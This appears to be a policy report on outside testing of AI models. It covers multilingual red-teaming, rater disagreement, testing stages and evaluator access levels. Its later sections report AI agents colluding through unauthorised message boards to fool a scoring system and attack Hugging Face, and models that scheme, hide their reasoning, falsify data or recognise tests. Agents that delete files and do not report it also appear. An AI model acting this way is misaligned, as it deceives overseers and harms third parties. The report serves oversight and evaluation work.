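A model may refuse an insulting request in English but fulfil it in Tamil, and a tester who reads only English would miss this. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2025) argues that most AI testing deals with universal risks and does not adequately cover non-Western settings. Translating an English test helps catch requests that a model refuses in English but fulfils in another language, but it won't reveal insults that exist only in the other language or stereotypes about people from a particular province.

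In November and December 2024, IMDA held a challenge with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs public tests of AI. More than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in four models, in English and in regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA explains that no one party could test across so many languages and cultures, so the participants had to come from many places.

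Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* gives the main results. The 70% figure depends partly on how many attempts the participants made in each language, so it does not by itself prove that safeguards are weaker in regional languages. In 86.1% of the incidents, a single prompt was enough to produce the bias, so an ordinary user could encounter it without trying to trick the model. The models tested included Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3.1, which are now far from the frontier.

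The 2026 edition turned to data leakage, which occurs when an application reveals information it should keep private. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) records more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that they again found the weaknesses more pronounced in regional languages than in English, and warns that safeguards can fail when users change language or script, or use local slang. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom have also led a joint exercise to improve how evaluators test models across languages, according to Singapore AISI.

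### When raters disagree

A virologist can make a mistake about a protocol, but the question has a factual answer. Whether a joke about immigrants is harmful is a different kind of question, and people from different backgrounds may answer it differently even after careful thought.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied this by having 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Most such datasets have three to five raters per conversation. The researchers recruited raters from several ethnic groups and generations, then removed 19 whose work was careless, leaving 104. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or company policy.

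Just over 60% of the 36,400 verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Safety experts from inside the company also labeled each conversation, and their label differed from that of the majority of raters in 34% of cases. In 30% of cases only the expert labeled the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority of raters did.

These experts also write the guidelines that the company's raters follow, so some of the gap between their labels and the public's may come from rules that ordinary people do not know or do not care about. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that the experts caught about 100 dangers that the public missed. Choosing experts rather than a crowd can change the label on a third of the material, but we cannot tell from these numbers which label is right.

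A majority vote also hides who disagreed. If 13 of the 104 raters call a joke unsafe, the joke passes with 87.5% of the vote. That may be reasonable if the 13 have nothing in common, but if they are the only raters who belong to the group the joke is about, the vote discards the best evidence available. Still, members of a group don't always agree. Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic traits mattered more than others, and that which ethnic group agreed most among itself depended on how they measured agreement. They also acknowledge that some of the disagreement may come from mistakes or badly designed questions.

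In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to preserve disagreement between raters and still reach a verdict. Their 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations with a model in January 2024. For attacks on a demographic group, members of that group normally judged the result, while doctors and other medical professionals judged medical answers and fact-checkers judged claims about public affairs. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person from the same background read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

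According to Weidinger and colleagues, matching judges to the group under attack produced more sensitive ratings. More sensitive judges flag more, which helps if the extra flags are real harms and wastes effort if not. Reviewers can use the written reasons to check whether each flag is a real harm.

### Harms that nobody put on the list

Weidinger and colleagues also compared what different red teams had spent their time on. They sorted conversations into 20 themes, using transcripts from an earlier Anthropic exercise, their own study and a public exercise at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention. They also included real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The table shows the share of each collection that fell under each of five themes.

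| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The red teams specialised in different themes, but together they nearly ignored the one that users complained about most, partly because of what the organisers asked for. Participants in STAR focused their red-teaming attacks on women and ethnic minorities because they were instructed to, so the table is poor evidence that people from different backgrounds find different flaws, and better evidence that whoever writes the instructions decides what testers find. The users' flags also need careful interpretation, since people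 may flag advice that is useless but not harmful.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from an American civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed audit system could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, and an auditor could complete every check such a law requires and still miss what matters to applicants.

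Tech Policy Press also points out that an auditor's working definition of a risk can leave other risks unexamined. Developers do not always have a full list of risks either. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on managing AI risks and found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

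Social scientists and affected groups can add to such lists because they look at different things. A sociologist might follow a few hundred people for a year to see whether people who confide in a chatbot stop calling their friends, which no test of single answers would reveal. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* names nonconsensual sexual images among the serious risks of AI. A woman who has spent months trying to get fake pictures of herself taken down could tell an engineer which requests produced them, where they spread, and why a filter that blocks only celebrities' names would not have helped her.

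The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that impartial assessors need to be free of constraints on what they investigate if they are to bring relevant risks to light. But investigating more harms leaves less time for each. A team with 500 hours could spend 50 on each of ten harms or five on each of a hundred, and five hours may be too few to find anything.

### The case for a few deep specialists

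That trade-off supports a serious reply to the Center's warning. If a model could help somebody start an epidemic, that danger may deserve more attention than many lesser ones, and very few people can assess it. One virologist's judgment of whether a protocol would work is more reliable than the opinions of a thousand members of the public. OpenAI writes that effective outside evaluation requires specialised expertise, and that its more sensitive forms of access require strict security. A small group also reduces the risk of leaks.

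The argument is sound for deciding whether a known danger is real. It is less convincing for deciding which dangers to study, because a virologist has no special insight into hiring, loneliness or Tamil slang. It also doesn't support using only one kind of specialist. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for several evaluators with different expertise, each with deep technical knowledge of its own area.

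How testing can be organized also depends on the harm. Testing a model for stereotypes in Thai needs many people, but it can be open to the public because it reveals nothing dangerous. Testing whether a model helps with weapons needs only a few people, working with restricted access. These two kinds of testing compete for money and the developer's attention, but they don't need the same testers.

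### Why wider participation is difficult

Many experts have never tried to make a model fail. A psychiatrist may ask one sensible question, get a sensible answer and stop. In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, a blog post for clinicians, epachesky describes a gap between what AI researchers do on mental health and what clinicians can follow. Good instructions can partly make up for inexperience. STAR gave each red teamer a rule to make the model break, a level of aggression, a type of use and sometimes a group to target, but let them choose the topic. Such instructions spread attacks more evenly, but they may steer people away from flaws that only they would have thought of.

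The work can also be upsetting. Members of a demographic group wrote half of STAR's attacks on that group, since they often know best what abuse against them sounds like. So the people most affected by a harm have to write, read and rate it. Weidinger and colleagues gave participants time to rest and the option to stop, and paid them a living wage by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush.

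Confidentiality rules also keep some people out. OpenAI's sample contracts treat an unreleased model's outputs, and the work testers produce with it, as secret, and they require the company's approval before testers publish. A consulting firm can accept these terms, but a journalist, a trade union or a patients' group may not be able to, because their purpose is to speak in public. Some of them could still test the released product, but by then users are already exposed to it.

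Large panels are expensive. In the DICES study, the median time to rate a conversation was two minutes. If every rating took that long, 123 people rating 350 conversations would need about 1,400 hours, compared with under 60 for a panel of five. Those conversations had at most five turns each, and longer ones would take more time to rate. An hour of a virologist's or psychiatrist's time also costs far more than an ordinary rater's.

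Automation can reduce the cost of expert review. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) both describe studies that compared automated ratings with clinicians' ratings. If the ratings agree closely enough, a few clinicians can check a sample while software rates the rest. Simulated testers are a weaker substitute. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) found that its artificial personas made attacks more varied but fell far short of real expertise and lived experience, and were sometimes stereotypes.

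A developer can consult patients, teachers and community leaders, thank them in the system card, and then release the same model it had already planned to release. This wastes the participants' time and may lead the public to believe that they approved the product. One safeguard is to publish which recommendations the developer adopted and why it rejected the others. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, although it was responding to technical assessors rather than members of the public. Consulting people earlier also helps, because a week before release they can ask for a warning label but can hardly ask for a different model.

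### Do varied teams make models safer?

There is fairly good evidence that people with different backgrounds and training judge models differently. The 34% gap in DICES came from people reading identical conversations, so differences in the material cannot explain it. In the clinical studies, professionals rejected some answers that looked helpful. Little research is needed to show that judging stereotypes in regional languages requires people who can read those languages.

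There is much less evidence that this variety makes models safer. The most encouraging evidence comes from Transluce, which found that newer models did much better than older ones. According to Axios, OpenAI says it works closely with clinicians, and Anthropic credits safeguards that include expert-informed training. But over the same period, families sued OpenAI, Google and others after suicides, regulators expressed concern, and models became more capable generally. Any of these could have produced much of the improvement, and Transluce's comparison cannot separate their effects from those of expert input.

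Singapore's two challenges don't show whether developers learned from earlier results either. The 2024 challenge looked for stereotypes in models, while the 2026 one looked for data leaks in applications. A developer could have fixed everything found in the first and still done badly in the second, where regional languages were still the weaker point.

A direct test of whether varied expertise helps would use two copies of one model. A team of engineers would search one copy for harms, and a mixed team of the same size would search the other for the same number of hours. The developer would repair what each team reported, spending equally on both copies, and a separate group would then test the copies for harms that neither team had seen in advance. The mixed team would probably do best on distress, local stereotypes and other harms that depend on knowing how particular people live and talk.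 Adding members of the public to a team of virologists might make no difference for harms involving weapons design.

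## At which stages should outsiders test a model?

Outside experts have usually tested models in the last weeks before release, or after it. But a model exists in some form long before then. Its developer saves checkpoints throughout training, often uses unfinished versions inside the company, and keeps changing the model after release. Outsiders who test early can influence how the model turns out, but they are testing a version the public will never use. By the time they can test the real product, the developer can do little more than add filters or postpone the launch.

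| Stage | What outsiders can learn | What the developer can still change | What usually prevents testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | How a behaviour arises, and whether it later drops out of sight | Training data, rewards, whether to continue | Secrecy about training methods |
| Internal deployment | What the model does with real work and company systems | Who uses it, for what, and under what monitoring | Outsiders may not know the model exists |
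| Near-final version | How something close to the released model behaves | Safeguards and the release date | Only days remain before launch |
| Limited release | How selected customers use the model | Safeguards, and who gets access next | Confidentiality, and unrepresentative customers |
| General release | How the product holds up against the public | Safeguards, or withdrawal of the model | Little, for tests of the public product |
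| Later updates | Whether earlier results still hold | The update itself | The cost of repeating tests |
| Publication of the weights | Almost anything about the finished model | Nothing in copies people have downloaded | Computing costs |

### Checkpoints saved during training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders study the later part of training, when the developer shapes a model's behaviour with examples and rewards. The least intrusive way is to question checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training, or to send the developer tests to run on them. With more access, outsiders could read the training material, including the tasks the model practised on and how the developer scored its answers. They could also review a log of what went wrong during the run and what the staff did about it.

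The proposal is mainly about scheming. By the end of training, a scheming model might misbehave only when nobody could catch it, and its written reasoning might no longer reveal its aims, so testers would find nothing. Halfway through training, the same model might have been clumsier or more open, so testing a checkpoint from that stage could reveal the scheming. Apollo is very uncertain but thinks it likely that scheming is easier to detect during training. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting the proposal.

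The log matters because a developer can remove the evidence of a problem without removing the problem. For example, staff might notice a model reasoning about how to fool the software that grades it, then add training examples with more innocent reasoning until the alarming passages stop. The model may have stopped trying to fool the software, or it may only have stopped writing about it. Any one such repair can be sensible, but after twenty of them a clean transcript from the finished model is weak evidence that the problems are gone, and an outsider who has not seen the log will not know that.

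Secrecy is the main obstacle to letting outsiders study a training run. Training data is valuable to a competitor only in bulk, so a developer can protect it by having evaluators work on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. But an idea about how to train a model may fit into one sentence that an evaluator can remember, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement to protect it. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers also hesitate to open a training run to people with no experience of assessing one, and that outsiders can't get the experience without a run to study. It suggests starting with an old run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

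OpenAI's November pilots are a first attempt at this. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert human control, and METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the run it is assessing.

### The early version of Claude Opus 4

Outside tests of an unfinished model can reveal serious problems. In 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4 to test. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic wrote that it had since largely fixed a fault that made early versions too willing to follow harmful instructions.

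Anthropic got the result early enough to act on it. If a finding like this had come three days before launch, the company would have had to choose between a long delay and releasing the model against advice.

But Apollo's list contains no result for the finished Opus 4. Readers learned from Apollo that an unreleased version was unusually deceptive, but they had to rely mostly on Anthropic for the claim that the released version was better. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report that summer gave that claim some support, though METR assessed Anthropic's argument and did not repeat Apollo's tests.

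Running the same tests on both versions would remove part of the doubt. Apollo took a step toward this in July 2026, when it compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with recent models and with checkpoints from before its release. But if the final model deceives less than an early checkpoint, the comparison alone cannot show whether the developer removed the deception or taught the model to hide it. An evaluator would also need the log of repairs to tell which.

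### Models at work inside the company

Developers use new models for their own programming and research, often long before customers get them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that the usual testing before release overlooks this period. Unlike a car, which mainly endangers people after it is sold, a frontier model can endanger people while it is still a company secret, so a test in the week before launch comes too late. Before then, thieves may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals nobody intended while it works on the company's own systems.

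METR asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before their staff use a model widely. It also wanted them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, because training is hard to reverse. A company can end the harm from customers' or staff's use of a model by withdrawing their access, but the trained model remains on its servers, where someone can steal it. METR still considered testing before release probably necessary to guard against customers who would use a model for cybercrime or weapons.

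By September 2026 Apollo Research could cite actual incidents, arguing that testing a model's final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who receives only the finished model also cannot tell whether the company monitors all internal use of it, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which further weakens late testing. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had said in July that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported.

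Testing at this stage is harder to organise than Hobbhahn's remark suggests. A release has a date, a name and a system card, but a company may be using many experimental models at once without announcing any of them. Someone has to choose which ones outsiders should test, and so far the developer has made that choice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Some had no valid solution because of an oversight by the people who wrote them. METR found that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat were usually those stuck on these exercises. On 8 July the agents set up a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and began working together to fool the scoring system. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring system worked. The activity died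 down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype "not intended for release." A rule that outsiders must test every model before release would therefore never have applied to it.

METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo, had tested Sol. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its evaluation of the model to 26 June. The system card with Apollo's results is from 9 July, a day after the agents opened their message board. Apollo had found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That may well have been correct, but it gave no warning of what a different model would do that week.

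So the incident is strong evidence that testing only finished models is not enough, but weaker evidence that earlier outside testing would have prevented the attack. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An evaluator reading training records that month might have noticed this two months before the attack. But OpenAI's own staff could have read the same records, and the attack still happened. To prevent the attack, an outsider would have needed to be looking for this kind of cooperation and to have some way to make the company respond.

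Afterwards OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate the incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as the only external investigation of the breach.

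On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The researchers would establish which models took part, what instructions the models had received, and what they did in what order. The researchers would also study the agents' reasoning, whether the agents hid their actions, and how far they cooperated. OpenAI added a question about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers were also not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair. The study period ended on 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure over the following days.

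The investigators also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not run the model again with one thing changed. If they had given it only solvable exercises, for example, they could have learned whether the impossible ones set off the cheating.

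OpenAI first planned for two days. After the researchers reported gaps in their data, the company invited them back twice. They began with about 285 records of individual agents' work and ended with about 1,300, and they expanded and revised their report considerably. They first thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work, so a report written after two days would have contained that mistake.

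Readers who discussed METR's report on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the terms of the investigation. One was glad that OpenAI had allowed it but thought the team far too small and its questions far too narrow. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice given the researchers more than it first promised. Both are right. Six days were enough to produce a detailed account of one week in July, but not to find out why the model behaved as it did. An evaluator needs to know that to judge whether the next model will do the same.

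### Testing companies by the calendar

METR had already tried a schedule that did not depend on releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going.

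The report concerns "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR examined what harm the agents could do (means), whether they might attempt it (motive), and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them (opportunity). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

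The attack on Hugging Face began less than two months after publication. OpenAI had started the agents involved, so they may not fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. But METR had warned in May about agents acting without permission inside these companies, and the tests of individual models had produced no comparable warning.

A serious weakness of the arrangement was that any participant could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its private information. The four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and left. If companies with alarming results are the most likely to leave, a report of this kind will tend to make the industry look safer than it is. METR itself disclosed this term and described the exercise as a pilot not designed to provide robust accountability. A concession like this may have been necessary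 to get four competitors to take part.

Assessments done on set dates also leave gaps. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, so neither exercise covered mid-March to August. OpenAI's models started setting up message boards during that gap. More frequent assessments would shorten such gaps, and evaluators who stay inside a company could close them.

### The last days before release

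Most outside testing still happens on a near-final version, and evaluators have little time for it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked it, so it is best used as a guide to the system cards and METR reports it quotes. The table gives periods from those documents, along with Apollo's own figure for GPT-6 Astra.

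| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
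| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The first figure for o3 comes from OpenAI and the second from METR, and they agree if OpenAI counted working days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. None of these tests lasted that long, although METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the release.

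Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting less time, sometimes days where they used to get weeks. The table isn't enough to confirm this trend, because the testers and their tasks differ and many system cards don't give a testing period.

Short testing periods limited what Apollo Research could conclude about two models. It received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, for a launch on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. It did report results for GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often remarked that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

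UK AISI also tested Astra before its public release, with less reassuring results. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity exercises more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. This is consistent with Apollo's figures, since falsifying data and attacking a supplier's software are different kinds of misbehaviour. But a developer with time for only one of the two tests would have been misled about whether the new model behaved better than the old one. UK AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the date of Astra's system card.

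Evaluators have much more time in the November pilots at OpenAI, but Transluce and Apollo are studying how OpenAI trains and tests its models and do not have to judge a particular model before its launch.

### Limited and general release

Some developers first give a finished model to selected customers, or hold back one of its features, and outside testing can continue in the meantime. OpenAI's outside red teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, although the company launched the model on 13 May. GPT-4o's new voice mode reached the public only after they had finished, so they could still influence how it worked. A limited release also shows how people use a model in practice, and the developer can decide not to widen the release. However, the first customers may use the model differently from later ones. For example, a trial with a few hundred security engineers would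 not show how lonely teenagers use a chatbot.

After general release, outsiders can test a model without being invited. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It contains 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, and the company has committed to running each new release on the benchmarks and publishing every result. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

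Public testing also allows a scale that is impossible in three days. In a Gray Swan competition from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke through the safeguards 157,308 times, or about once in 36 attempts, but roughly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. A small team testing a model before release might easily consist only of people who would fail, and so report that the safeguards had held.

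By this time the public is already exposed to whatever the testers find. The developer can strengthen its filters or withdraw the model, but customers who have built products on it will object to losing it. The tracker covers only models that people outside the company can use, so it could not have included OpenAI's prototype. So far it has results for 54 models on chemical weapons but only 20 on cheating.

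### Publication of the weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, gives outsiders the best access they can have to a finished model. They can examine its internal workings, retrain it, and repeat each other's experiments without asking permission. METR evaluated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 without being invited, and published each report six or seven weeks after DeepSeek released the model.

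METR's findings could not have changed the copies that people had already downloaded. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct a mistake in the safeguards the same afternoon. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. The most important tests therefore have to come before publication, and they should include an attempt to retrain the model for harmful purposes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A delay of a few weeks is easiest to justify at this stage.

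### What should trigger a new test

Test results go out of date when a developer changes the model, and they may not carry over even to a closely related model. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon appear in Gray Swan's tracker six days apart. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate of 8.0%, so Neon's result would have been a poor estimate of Hydrogen's.

Repeating every test after every change is not practical. Apollo lists results for six OpenAI models between 11 December 2025 and 3 September 2026, on average 53 days apart. A team that took twenty business days, or 28 calendar days, to test each model would spend more than half its time on OpenAI alone. Tests also need replacing when they become too easy for newer models. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which cost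 $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Delaying a release can also harm users, because the new model may be safer than the one it replaces. Customers waiting for a model like Gemini 4 Neon might spend the extra weeks using one like Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheats far more often.

UK AISI has suggested testing when the risk is likely to have risen. This could be when a model, in training or in use, beats the previous best scores on general benchmarks, or when a released product undergoes a major change, such as gaining web search or a service that lets customers retrain the model. Progress elsewhere can also justify a new test if it lets people get more out of an unchanged model. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers outside assessment most valuable when a model approaches a dangerous threshold or relies on a new kind of safeguard.

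These rules are a sensible way to save evaluators' time, but they mostly concern what a model can do. OpenAI called the prototype behind the July attack the "highly-persistent internal model". Its persistence was part of what made it dangerous, and a benchmark of general ability might not have distinguished it from other models. Signs of a new habit, such as the message boards in May, should therefore also trigger a test, whatever the model's scores.

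Much of the delay is avoidable because, as Apollo Research points out, outsiders can study checkpoints while training continues. They could use those months to get to know the model and build tests that suit it, which is the slow part, and then spend the final week repeating a fixed set of tests on the release version. This schedule would have helped with Claude Opus 4.6, where Apollo lacked the time to develop its experiments. It would also have answered the main doubt about Apollo's result for the early version of Opus 4. If the outsiders find something serious, the schedule no longer saves time, but the developer ought to wait in that case.

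METR's minimum of testing before wide internal use may not be enough, because a model can do harm during a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, with an unintended route to the internet. For a model like that, outsiders would have to check the test environment before the first large test.

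## How much access, time and computing power do outside evaluators need?

An evaluator needs permission to inspect the developer's systems to check a test environment before a test begins. Most outside evaluators have had much less access. They send text to a model and read its replies, sometimes for only a few days. Whether this is enough depends on what they want to find out. A few thousand questions can show that a model treats two groups of people differently, but they may never reveal that it is hiding something.

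### From black-box to white-box access

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers, each of which produces new numbers called "activations". After the last layer, the model gives every possible next word a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a word. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the words the model picked.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from there to full access. Its black-box step is broader than the name suggests and can include checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought, and a switch that turns off the input and output filters. Even with all of these, the result depends heavily on how well the evaluator writes prompts, because nobody can try every possible input.

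Grey-box access lets an evaluator see the model's word probabilities and some of its activations, change how it picks words, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the chosen words needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer, while one who sees the probabilities can read off the figure after one attempt. The probabilities help much less with long tasks, because a model can complete them in countless ways. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better estimate of what a determined customer, or someone who stole the model, could make it do.

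White-box access adds all the activations and the gradients, which show how the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. Software can use gradients to search for an input that breaks the safeguards, so the evaluator does not have to guess one. The evaluator can also alter activations while the model runs. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training, which OpenAI announced in November, presumably requires some white-box access.

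### Documents, training data and staff

Evaluators need some information that is not in the model. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: what went into the training data, how the product is set up, what the developer's own tests found, and which safeguards it uses. A developer can disclose a little or a lot of each.

A developer can share more or less detail about its own tests with an outside evaluator. At a minimum, it can confirm that its results do not contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. It can also describe its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. If it shares the full transcripts, the evaluator can work out whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test.

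Developers have been more guarded about training data. A list of the topics a company excluded gives evaluators a rough idea of what the model has not learned. An estimate of how much dangerous material got past the filters would be more useful, and permission to search the data would be better still. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have provided more than a list of excluded topics.

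Staff can explain what documents leave out. Apollo Research notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A release checklist shows that someone ticked a box, but only that person can say how long they had to look into the matter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to interview people from several departments and compare their answers with the written policy.

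### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. Access Level 1, which might suit a minor update, pairs black-box access with basic information, plus considerable detail about the safety filters so that evaluators can judge whether they work. Level 2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of the company's own tests, for a model that is clearly more capable than the last. Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data, for when the release decision depends on the result.

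They consider level 2 within reach of frontier developers today. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as the filters' scores and known weaknesses. But even level 1 requires the 20 business days specified in the European code of practice, longer than any pre-release test in the earlier table.

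The levels were meant to give everyone a common vocabulary but have not yet done so. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the work of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It adopts the three levels but moves the raw chain of thought and the developer's standing instructions to the model from level 1 to level 2. Brundage and colleagues count access to the scores behind each word as black-box, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. A reader who learns only that an evaluator had "black-box access" therefore can't tell whether the evaluator read the model's reasoning. The AI Evaluator Forum asks embedded evaluators to disclose the nature of their access, and a plain list of what they received would be more informative than a level.

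### What each kind of audit could conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far others can rely on an auditor's conclusion. The table gives an example of what an auditor could say at each level and what the audit could still miss.

| Level | Length and rough cost | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests found no sign of a certain dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
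| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs; problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has done no large training run without disclosing it | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

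At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. At level 3 the auditor needs authority to examine any system or decision. Level 4 uses methods from arms control, with unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering, and technicians who take sample chips apart to look for alterations. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

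They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They also give no error rates for the levels, so a reader can rank two audits but cannot tell how many more problems the better one would catch.

### Trading access for data and computing power

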